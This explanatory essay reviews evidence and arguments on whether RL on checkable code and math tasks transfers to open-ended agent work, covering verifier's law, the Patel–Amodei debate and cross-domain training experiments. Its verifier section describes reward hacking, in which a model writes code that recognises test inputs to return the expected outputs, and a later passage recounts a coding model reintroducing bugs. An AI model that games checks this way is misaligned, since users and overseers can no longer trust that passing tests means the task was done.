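# Transfer of agent skills from verifiable coding and math training to open-ended work

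## Training on checkable tasks and what would count as transfer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps: it calls a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes. Much of the recent progress in agents comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. RL works best when a computer can do the scoring, so much of it uses programming and mathematics, where a computer can run tests on a patch or compare an answer with the known one.

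Most professional work has no such check. No program can tell whether a business strategy is sound or whether a line of research will lead anywhere. Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another, and how much transfer there is from checkable tasks to other work is an open question. If training on code and math makes a model better at nearly everything, developers can keep scaling up the training they already know how to run. If it improves only code and math, each kind of open-ended work needs its own training method, and nobody has a good one for some kinds.

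An agent's task is checkable when it fixes a bug in a program that has a test suite, and open-ended when it chooses which experiment a team of machine-learning researchers should run next.

### One training step on a bug

*Agentic RL*, by the engineer Cameron Wolfe, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop with instructions, tools and an environment. When the agent is fixing the bug, the environment is a copy of the program's files, and the tools let the model search, edit and run them. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

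Someone first has to prepare the task so that the score shows whether the agent completed it. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires at minimum that the check return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. For a bug-fixing task, this means the tests must fail on the broken program and pass on the repaired one. Tests that pass on the broken program would reward an agent for doing nothing.

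The step then follows a general pattern that *ReSyn* (2026) describes. The training system gives the model the bug and lets it make several attempts, say eight, each in a separate copy of the files. The attempts differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. After each attempt, the system runs the tests and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. It then changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly, to make attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely. Then it moves to another bug.

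Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. Group relative policy optimization, a common method for the update, subtracts the group's average from each score. The average is 0.25, so the two passing attempts get +0.75 and the six failing ones get −0.25, before some rescaling. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the bug. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the main difficulty of such training is that successes may be rare, though the scores carry little noise.

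A single score at the end of a task applies to everything the agent did along the way. An agent that read the error message closely and an agent that guessed both get a 1 if they succeed. Some set-ups also score intermediate steps. Without those scores, training strengthens general habits, such as rerunning a program after each change, along with tricks that only help against test suites. Much of the disagreement about transfer is over how much of each the agent learns.

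Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main alternative, trains a model to imitate example responses from people or from a stronger model, so it needs somebody who can demonstrate the route. RL needs only a way to recognise a correct result, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL for language models, builds its case on that point. Wolfe describes an experiment called ToRL that compared the two. Its developers used RL to teach math models to write and run code while solving competition problems, starting from a base model (here, one with no training beyond its initial reading of text). A model with 7 billion parameters was 14.7 percentage points more accurate than an SFT baseline. The share of problems the model solved by writing code rose from 40% to 80% over 100 training steps, although no worked examples showed it when code would help. Before training, the ToRL team removed questions that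 were hard to verify, such as proofs.

### Scores from programs and scores from models

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its score from a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt is correct. A reward model does the scoring where no reference answer exists. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses, record which response each person prefers, and train a second neural network to predict those preferences. For a prompt x and a response y, the two scores are:

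- Verifier: R(x, y) = 1 if y matches the reference answer or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
- Reward model: R(x, y) = s, where s can be any number, and a higher s predicts that people would prefer the response as a whole.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes verifier-based rewards as reliable and hard for the model to manipulate. This is true only to the extent that the check covers what people want. METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, looked at agents' attempts on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked but was not easily usable as written, because of gaps in its tests, formatting or general quality. An agent can also exploit the check to earn a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

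A reward model could score the agent's choice of experiment, but it would be predicting how good the proposal looks to people like those who supplied the preferences, not whether the experiment would have taught the team anything.

A rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model uses to grade open-ended work, narrows that gap somewhat, and developers now use rubric scores as training rewards too. Writing good criteria takes work, and *DataPraxis* (2026), a paper on data-analysis tasks, checks whether the data fields each criterion mentions exist, whether a grader could tell from the output that the agent met it, whether it states one clear requirement, and whether recalculating from the data gives the conclusion it expects. A criterion for the choice of experiment, such as "names a result that would refute the hypothesis", can pass the first three checks, but the fourth has no equivalent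 because there is no result to recalculate yet.

### Wei's five properties and the verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a widely cited account of which tasks suit RL in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that some tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, take much longer to do than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People can make tasks easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases lets people check code without reading it.

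Wei's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
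5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

The bug has the first three properties and most of the fourth; METR's finding is why it doesn't fully have the fourth. It has little of the fifth, though Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a graded score. The choice of experiment has none of the five in full.

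Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since he offers no scale for measuring verifiability. His evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But he notes that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides better evidence for the asymmetry itself. In its experiments, language models graded their own solutions and those of other models. Sudoku, a logic problem called 3SAT and two collections of math problems were easier to check, relative to how hard they were to solve. On a second group of tasks, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

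The law concerns training on the task itself. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* also covers tasks that models can't practise directly. He argues that a model can practise a task to the extent that its environment can be reset, allows many attempts and scores each one automatically. On other tasks, models must improve through generalization, about which he says "fingers crossed", or through weaker means such as imitation. He expects progress on these tasks to lag, leaving models with a jagged profile, in which they are brilliant at puzzles with answers and ordinary elsewhere. How jagged the profile is depends on how much skill transfers from tasks they can practise to tasks they can't.

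Developers also cannot avoid the question of transfer by writing checks for everything. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that every field examined had some properties a program could certify, but that outside code and math these properties applied to a small share of items. Most public comments on regulations, for example, cite no legal authority that a program could look up, and most press releases state no figure that a company filing could confirm.

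### How hard-to-verify tasks differ

Tasks can be hard to check for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, distinguishes tasks such as code and math, which software can at least partly check, from tasks that are hard or expensive to verify. Expense is the easiest obstacle to overcome, because a developer with enough money can hire the experts or run the trials, and AI will probably take over tasks that are expensive to check sooner than those that are hard to check for other reasons.

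Delays in verification are harder to overcome. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. A strategy memo that makes predictions is easier to judge after six months, but RL needs so many attempts that waiting six months to score each one isn't feasible.

Subjective tasks do not become checkable with time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into fully verifiable ones, ideally verifiable ones (where a checker with the right supporting information can confirm an answer) and unverifiable ones (where raters keep disagreeing about the same response). It proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on unverifiable tasks, because a program that always gives the same verdict on a response must contradict some raters when they disagree. Their disagreement also adds noise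 to a reward built from their preferences.

*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and notes that an unclear goal can cause this. For example, "Improve the onboarding process" is fuzzy before anyone has produced an answer.

Checking can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a company can eventually judge hard-to-grade work, such as a document on company culture, by its effect on profit, and a research idea by its effect on benchmark scores. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has no equivalent check when the stakes are highest, because the direct test would be to deploy a possibly hostile system and see what happens.

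Some tasks look uncheckable only because models' attempts are all too poor to tell apart. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a published AI safety experiment, and its author scored each attempt against 14 requirements. The attempts by models before GPT-4o were so far from correct that a verifier could have done little to distinguish them, as with the bug that all eight attempts fail to fix. Once models began to produce partial solutions, scoring against the same requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

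Choosing the next experiment combines most of these obstacles. Running every candidate would cost too much, the value of the chosen one may take months to become clear, experienced researchers disagree, and the team may not have decided what it wants to find out. The team also never learns what the rejected experiments would have shown. Commercial work can be as hard to check. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from the research software company Elicit, gives the example of health economics, where drug companies estimate a medicine's cost-effectiveness from trials, economic models, indirect comparisons with other treatments and patient records. Elicit sees no easy way to check how well they do this.

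### New subject or lost check

A domain shift is a change in subject, tools or setting between training and use. People often confuse it with losing the ability to check the work, but either can happen without the other.

| | A program can check the result | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the training (software and machine learning) | Fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program that has tests | Choosing the next experiment |
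| New subject | Answering a law question that has a known answer | Writing a strategy memo for a law firm |

If a model trains on math and then does better on law questions with known answers, its skills have transferred only to a new domain. Subjects far from math can also have checkable answers. *CAPE* (2025) cites work by Su and colleagues in which different models largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry, economics and education were correct, provided that experts had written reference answers. A good result on such questions is weak evidence that the model can do open-ended work such as writing memos.

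The two tasks compared here, fixing bugs and picking experiments, differ in novelty as well as verifiability. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) classifies tasks on both dimensions. Routine bug fixes are familiar and checkable, while frontier research and product strategy are neither. An agent that fixes bugs well and picks experiments badly may therefore lack new ideas, regardless of how training affected its judgment. Two other kinds of task are better for telling these explanations apart: a new algorithm with a test suite is novel but checkable, and a standard report is familiar but needs a human reader. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also separates novelty from verifiability, predicting the strongest results on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

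### What different studies can show

If a developer trains a model only on bug fixing, and experts grade its choices of experiment before and after, transfer is the change in grade. Where it is possible to train directly on experiment choices, this change can be compared with the gain from the same amount of direct training. Broad transfer would mean a gain close to that from direct training, and similar gains on memos and essays. A small gain might mean that the agent reads its logs more carefully but is no better at judging which experiments are worth running. The grades might also stay the same or fall. A fall is negative transfer, and could happen if the agent came to favour experiments that quickly produce a clean number over more informative ones.

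The tasks of interest are by definition hard to grade, so their grades need careful interpretation. A pass/fail grade can hide improvement among attempts that fail. In the reproduction experiment with 14 requirements, nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

Isolating transfer requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers train copies of one base model on different data, keep everything else equal, and test all the copies on tasks that none of them practised. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also varies the training prompts and the type of reward separately, so that a gain can be traced to one or the other. However, its main models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters and write a single response per prompt, with no tools or long tasks, so its results may not hold for an agent that works for hours.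 Inspecting a trained model can help explain the mechanism, for instance by showing whether it now solves problems that the base model never solved in many tries. Whether developers need transfer at all is a separate question, which researchers can test by training directly on open-ended work.

Tests of finished commercial models, by contrast, cover the most capable systems on realistic work, but companies mostly do not disclose how they trained these models. If a new model writes better strategy memos than the last one, the cause could be transfer from code, but it could equally be rubric training on memos, thousands of examples from consultants, or a larger base model. Elicit, for one, expects larger initial training to help more with hard-to-verify tasks than RL does. A persistent weakness is better evidence about transfer than an improvement. If a model still chooses experiments badly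 after an enormous amount of practice on checkable tasks, transfer from that much practice was not enough to fix the weakness, whatever other training the model had.

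## Arguments for and against broad transfer

People took sides on transfer before anyone had run good experiments on it, and much of the debate still rests on argument and daily experience with models. In spring 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner posed two questions that frame the debate in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. She asked where besides math and coding developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement in the automatically graded areas will carry over to other tasks. In her view, fast progress needs either automatic grading to spread or skills to transfer.

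Toner's best guess is that automatic grading will reach a few more areas but still cover only a small share of what people want from AI. She thinks spillover will then be strong enough for a model to excel in many other areas after training on a small hand-made dataset, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples. She doesn't know how narrow each dataset would have to be, for example whether one could cover "be a personal assistant" or whether developers would need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings. Outsiders also struggle to tell spillover from new grading methods. OpenAI trained Deep Research, its web research agent, with RL on new browsing tasks, but Toner couldn't tell whether OpenAI had learned to grade such tasks at scale or whether earlier math and code training had made the model quick to learn them.

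### Reasons to expect transfer

One argument for transfer is that agents follow the same basic process in every kind of task. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, describes a loop in which the agent defines a goal, chooses an action, observes the result, updates its picture of the situation, compares that picture with the goal, and then stops or repeats. A long task contains hundreds of these loops, nested inside one another, and an agent can do well in one and still fail the task. In Surge's example, an agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions converts every price to a monthly figure, which makes comparison easy but hides an annual contract that renews next week. A coding agent makes much the same mistake when its bug fix satisfies one test but breaks another requirement.

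The argument runs as follows:

1. Every agent task, whatever its subject, consists of these loops.
2. Agents fail at long tasks mostly because they run the loops badly, and less often because they lack knowledge.
3. Practice on long tasks in one subject makes an agent run the loops better in general.
4. So practice in one subject improves work in others.

Surge compares broad transfer to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at code review. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it built the argument to explain an earlier result, in which training on office tasks raised a model's coding scores. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) support the argument with records of the model's steps. However, the result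 shows transfer to coding, where tests exist, and transfer to work without tests is the harder case.

Comparing the situation with the goal is the difficult step. When an agent fixes a bug, it can rely on tests for most of this comparison. When it picks the next experiment, it has to judge the choice itself, and practice with tests may not teach it how. If training helped an agent keep better track of its goals on open-ended tasks but experts graded its work no higher, that would count against the second premise, since poor control of the loop was evidently not what limited the quality of its work.

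A related argument is that models learn useful habits from math and code. Toner thinks they learned to notice a mistake and try again, and to split a problem into parts. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy making a similar point, that models develop such strategies spontaneously when they train on verifiable rewards. These habits don't depend on the subject, so they ought to help with a legal analysis as much as with a proof. Toner also cites an older finding that models trained on more code during pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) did better on reasoning problems unrelated to code.

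Backtracking only helps an agent that notices its mistakes, though, and a weak step in a strategy memo is harder to notice than an error that fails a test. If trained agents revise their memos as readily as their programs but the memos don't improve, the habit has transferred without its benefit.

The third argument is that developers don't have to teach each subject, because pretraining has already done it. A model has read a great deal of law, medicine and business, and RL gives it practice in using what it knows. Surge interprets its own result this way, saying that training on office work taught the model to apply the PowerShell it already knew rather than teaching it more. The argument would be weakened if heavily trained models kept writing bad memos because they lacked ordinary facts and conventions of the field. It is more convincing for facts than for judgment, since published text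 contains many finished memos but few records of the options their writers rejected.

### Reasons to doubt it

RL strengthens whatever raises the score, so a quality that the verifier doesn't measure gets no direct training. Toner gives the example of a poem that has to meet set constraints. The task has no single right answer, but it suits RL because a program can easily check the constraints. The program doesn't check whether the poem is any good. Similarly, tests on a bug fix don't measure whether another engineer can follow the code, and they can't measure whether the bug was worth fixing, because someone else chose it. Clarity, taste and choice of problem should therefore improve slowly or not at all.

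In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt judged that models had quite bad taste in many fields and that it was improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents. By taste he means good judgment in cases that aren't straightforward. He suspects that it comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the field concerned, and that it transfers poorly between fields. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. He often made up for it by having the agent do the project far more thoroughly than necessary, which meant a lot of low-value work.

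However, training can improve a quality it does not score directly if that quality helps the agent pass its tests. On a long task, an agent writes notes that it must later read, and muddled notes lead to failed tests. Training therefore rewards clear writing to some extent, at least when the model itself is the reader. It does not reward good choice of problem, even indirectly, as long as every training task is chosen in advance. The argument against broad transfer would fail if taste and problem choice improved in step with coding scores in a model that had no training aimed at them.

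Karpathy thinks models acquire general habits but narrow competence. In a 2026 talk summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that users "fly" on tasks that were part of the RL mix and struggle on those outside the training data. As an example, he said GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because of what the developers chose to put in the training data. He still expects AI to automate nearly everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

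An agent may also raise its score by learning the format its tools require, how a grader parses answers, or the template used to generate a set of tasks. New tasks from the same source share these regularities, so a good score on them doesn't rule this out.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks developers unintentionally make this worse. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains. Such models also score very well on hard tests. He thinks this happens because teams building RL tasks take inspiration from public benchmarks, and the models then generalise "dramatically worse than people". He also suggested, more simply, that RL may make models too single-minded.

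Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. But that student's advantage existed before the practice, and when Patel asked where it came from, Sutskever could only say that some people have "it". The comparison shows why a high score after enormous practice is poor evidence of general ability. It doesn't show that the practice failed to carry over, because the first student may still be a better programmer than he would have been without it. Equal gains on tests from unrelated sources would be evidence against both Sutskever's explanation and the worry about learned formats.

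### What developers' spending implies

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies' spending suggests they expect their models to generalise poorly. The companies pay an industry to build practice environments, such as one that teaches a model to use a web browser and another that teaches it to build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, and Patel argued that the companies wouldn't bother with these environments if they expected their models to generalise well or learn on the job.

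Patel anticipated two replies. The first is that the companies only need these skills to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the learning problem. He answered that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools, but thought that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He had met a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the table said they could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that human workers don't need a new training run for every small task like this, in every lab that prepares its slides differently.

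Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered him in February 2026 in *Dario Amodei*, another of Patel's interviews. He said Anthropic aims to train on enough different tasks for the model to generalise, rather than to cover every skill. He compared this to pretraining. GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to do things it had not been trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them. RL started with math contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and Amodei expects similar generalisation from it.

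Both men can explain the spending, so it is weak evidence for either view. Patel's argument also mixes transfer with learning on the job. A model might apply good working habits in every new field and still be unable to learn how one lab prepares its slides. Amodei's parallel is also flawed. The internet contains novels and strategy memos, but every RL task needs some kind of score, so even a very broad mix of tasks will underrepresent work that is hard to score. The test is whether adding environments improves performance on work that none of them covers. If each one improves only its own kind of task, Patel is right about generalisation.

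Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others, though he offered no measurement. His small doubt about very capable AI within ten years concerns work like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him. It argues that trained skills often work outside the training tasks, only less well, and that many unverifiable jobs contain parts a program can check. The 2025 forum post *A Bear Case* predicts the opposite, that RL "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" and that workarounds will bring only a fixed improvement.

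### Checking during the work

An agent can do badly on open-ended work even if its skills have transferred, because such work gives no feedback that would reveal its mistakes. This reasoning comes from a post by Greenblatt. He estimated that public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. His estimate was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, most of which are harder to check. He had expected a factor of about 4.

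He argues that easy checking both supplies rewards in training and lets an agent write its own tests and work against them for as long as its budget lasts, so the agent can recover from most bad decisions. He therefore distinguishes tasks the agent can check as it works, tasks only the developer can check (such as a question with a hidden answer key), and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. His impression is that performance drops a great deal from the first type to the second, and much less from the second to the third.

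If Greenblatt is right, much of the advantage of coding comes from having tests to run during the work, and less of it from having trained on tests. The small second drop, from work models can practise to work they can't, would fit broad transfer. But the drop would also be small if practice on developer-checkable tasks didn't help much. Greenblatt's ranking is an impression, and he reports no measurements behind it. Evidence that agents perform about as well without tests to run as with them would count against it.

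His own trials suggest that another factor matters. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. On a research task, which involved improving something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Both kinds of task were easy to check, so lack of verification can't explain the difference.

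Replies to the Redwood Research post on LessWrong raised more doubts about what checkability explains. One commenter argued that the large software projects were easy to split up. A big team could finish them by fixing one failing test at a time, with each person staying only a few days, so the true horizon might be days or a week. Greenblatt thought this was reasonably likely under that way of measuring. Another commenter said people were confusing tasks that can't be verified with tasks that need good rules of thumb. The commenter put research in the second group, since AI companies pay very high salaries for research taste instead of hiring more people. Testing agents on software that is easy to check but hard to split up, such as programs built around a difficult algorithm, would help separate these explanations. If agents do much worse on such software, Greenblatt's figure is due more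 to how easily the projects split up than to their tests.

### Two guesses at the size of the spillover

Gavin Leech wrote in his year-end review, *AI in 2025* (2025), that transfer from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one was still unclear after two years of trying. He regarded xAI's Grok 4 as a major test of scaling up RLVR, and found it excellent on benchmarks but more uneven than any other model. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that Claude Opus 4.5 could explain a paper and suggest follow-up experiments, and that a model with pretraining alone surely couldn't do as well. Leech accepted that point but gave one of the few numerical estimates of transfer, guessing that spillover to unverified tasks was under 10%, where 100% would mean a fully proportional improvement.

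Somebody then asked about Claude's improvement at Pokémon. Leech suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude on the game, but withdrew the suspicion when another reader pointed to a statement on the game's live stream that it hadn't. The improvement is an example of transfer to a new subject, but not to unverifiable work, since a program can tell whether a player has won a battle.

Leech had also asked the commenter who disagreed with him for a number. The commenter estimated how many times more training samples a model needs on verifiable tasks to do as well on a nearby unverifiable task as it would after practicing that task directly. For a model that practices on more olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs, the commenter's guess was 3 to 10 times.

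Suppose training raises a verifiable benchmark by 20 points, from 60 to 80. What each guess implies for an open-ended task depends on some simplifications:

| Guess | Simplifying assumption | Gain on the open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% spillover | Both scores start at 60 | Under 2 points |
| Under 10% spillover | Open-ended score starts at 20, and improvement means the share of the remaining gap that closes | Under 4 points |
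| 3 to 10 times the samples | Gains are proportional to the number of samples | About 2 to 7 points |
| 3 to 10 times the samples | Gains grow with the square root of the number of samples | About 6 to 12 points |

Both sample-based rows also assume that the same amount of direct practice would have raised the open-ended score by 20 points. On that assumption, verifiable practice is worth between a third and a tenth as much, so proportional gains would be 20/3 ≈ 6.7 and 20/10 = 2 points. Training usually has diminishing returns, as the commenter noted, so the square-root row is probably more accurate. All four rows treat a point on one test as equal to a point on the other, which is doubtful when one score comes from a program and the other from experts who disagree.

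The guesses overlap at about 2 points, but they have different consequences for developers. If spillover is a fixed share of the verifiable gain, it stops when the verifiable benchmark reaches 100, and at 10% it can add at most 10 points to an open-ended score that starts equally low. If verifiable training instead needs some multiple of the samples to produce the same open-ended gain, developers can make up the difference by training longer, provided they have enough hard problems left. Even at 10 times the samples, this would be cheaper wherever an expert-graded attempt costs more than 10 times as much as a program-graded one. The multiple could be much larger for less similar tasks. Bug fixing and choosing experiments, for example, are probably further apart than solving olympiad problems and writing clear proofs.

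## Experiments moving from math and code to other checkable subjects

When a subject has answers a program can check, researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on another. Two groups did this in 2025 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) found that RLVR improved models in the subjects they were trained on but, on average, made them worse in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) found that a model trained by RL only on math also improved at code, science questions, planning and conversation.

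Both groups tested models that answer questions, not agents that act over many steps. *Where and What to Reward?* found that gains in open-ended chat level off when a verifier provides the score.

### Eighteen released models before and after RL

Hu and colleagues started from 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and narrowed them down to 18 whose developers had disclosed what data they used for RL. They ran each one, along with its base model, on 16 benchmarks: four in math, seven in code, and five that they call knowledge-intensive, covering medicine, law, finance and the checking of claims against tables. A benchmark counted as inside the training domain if the model had practised that subject and as outside if it hadn't. The change in accuracy for a domain is

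Δ = Σ N·R·(A_after − A_before) / Σ N·R

where the sums run over the domain's benchmarks, N is the number of questions in a benchmark, R is how many times the model took it, and A is accuracy. Benchmarks with more questions therefore count for more.

On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points inside the training domain and lost 3.19 outside it. Twelve of the 18 models did worse outside the domain, and the median change there was about −2.5 points, so a few outliers don't explain the loss. The gain was less consistent, since eight models got worse inside the domain and the median gain was only 1.7 points.

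Some of the individual changes are too big to be changes in reasoning skill. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on code, gained 30 points inside its domain and lost 23 outside. Its base model solved 0.5% of the easy programming problems in the MBPP benchmark, and the trained model solved 76.8%. The base model was probably giving answers the grader couldn't read. Accuracy on legal questions fell from 61.7% to 17.5% after training, which could also be a formatting problem.

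Models trained only on math gained 2.18 points on math and 4.77 on code, and models trained only on code gained 9.49 on code and 15.44 on math. Models trained on math, code or both lost 0.27 points on the knowledge benchmarks, but Hu and colleagues report that models trained on knowledge gained 21.40 points on math and 12.16 on code.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Two of the models were trained on finance, and both scored below their base models on three of the four math benchmarks. Among models with no math or code in their listed RL data, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano had the largest math gain, rising from 2.9% to 56.2% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition exam, after RL on instruction following. A released model can differ from its listed base model by more than one round of RL, so comparing the two can't establish what caused the gain.

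### One small model trained on three subjects

To remove such differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 40,000 math problems, one on 40,000 coding problems, and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects, after filtering out math, code and plain fact recall. Every copy used the same algorithm and settings and went through its data once. Each copy improved on its own training set, with average reward rising by 9.7% for math, 21.7% for code and 71.0% for the other subjects.

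The table gives simple averages of the percentage-point changes on each benchmark, calculated from the paper's full results. It separates FinBench, the finance benchmark, from the other four knowledge benchmarks.

| Copy trained on | Math (4) | Code (7) | Medicine, law and tables (4) | FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +2.9 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −7.3 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −4.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −10.6 |

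Math practice helped code, but not the reverse. Knowledge practice helped math a little but made the model worse at knowledge questions. When results are weighted by number of questions, as in the paper, the math-trained copy gained 3.13 points on math and lost 1.81 on everything else. The paper reports a significant overall loss outside the training domain for the math and code copies, and no significant overall gain for any copy.

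Most of the drop in scores on knowledge questions comes from FinBench, the finance benchmark. Without it, the copies trained on math and code are level with the base model. The copy trained on knowledge questions lost the most on FinBench, so distance from the training subject can't explain the drop. Scores on LegalBench, the law benchmark, barely changed. Every copy scored between 58.4% and 59.1%, compared with 58.6% before training, so LegalBench is a weak test of transfer.

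The results also vary between runs. Hu and colleagues repeated the math training for longer. After one pass through the data, the second model scored 30.8% on a medical benchmark, compared with 23.3% for the first. On MATH-500, the second scored 72.6% and the first 87.1%. These differences are larger than nearly all the transfer effects in the table.

Hu and colleagues explain the lopsided pattern by the kind of reasoning each subject needs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks, had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning (planning, calculating, checking and so on), and compared how often each kind of step occurred in each subject. On a scale where 0 means identical, math and code differed by 0.18, math and knowledge by 0.29, and code and knowledge by 0.69. This fits the finding that math and code are closely related. But the measure gives the same difference in both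 directions, so it can't explain why knowledge training would help math when math training doesn't help knowledge.

One proposed explanation is that reasoning about knowledge includes the skills used in math and code. But then training on knowledge questions should have helped most on knowledge questions, and it didn't. A simpler reading is that law and medicine benchmarks partly test facts, which RL does little to supply, while math benchmarks mostly test careful work over several steps, which a model can practise on any question that has an answer. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) is consistent with this reading. It reports that models trained by RLVR on specialist subjects, without any math data, showed no significant decline in general reasoning and some gains, including on AIME.

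*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the same one-way relation between math and code. It trained models to pick the best of several candidate solutions, and practice on math solutions improved their choice of code, while practice on code did little for math. The paper suggests that unit tests give noisier scores than math checkers and that judging code takes a wider range of skills. The first explanation doesn't fit the experiment by Hu and colleagues, who checked a sample of their scores by hand and found 99% of the code scores correct, against 94% for math. The second explanation might apply to their experiment.

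More math training widened the gap. After 100 steps, the second math run had gained 1.74 points on math and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,000 steps, it had gained 5.26 and lost 1.43. A model trained on a mix of about 13,300 problems from each subject gained 1.91 points on code but still lost 2.17 on knowledge and 3.62 on math. Hu and colleagues regard this as a lower limit for mixed training because they didn't try to find a good mixture.

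### Math by RL and math by imitation

Huan and colleagues also began with released models, more than 20 of them, and sorted the benchmarks into three groups. The math group has four benchmarks. The "other reasoning" group covers code (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA). The "non-reasoning" group covers conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following explicit instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up facts (HaluEval).

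To compare models that gained different amounts on math, they define a Transferability Index (TI). For each group g, they take the average relative gain over its benchmarks:

ΔR_g = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index for the non-reasoning group is then

TI_non = ΔR_non / ΔR_math × 100

and the one for other reasoning, TI_other, has the same form. An index of 100 means that the other group improved by as large a proportion as math did, and a negative index means that it got worse. All eight of the released SFT models in their comparison had a negative TI_non. Five of the six released RL models had a positive one.

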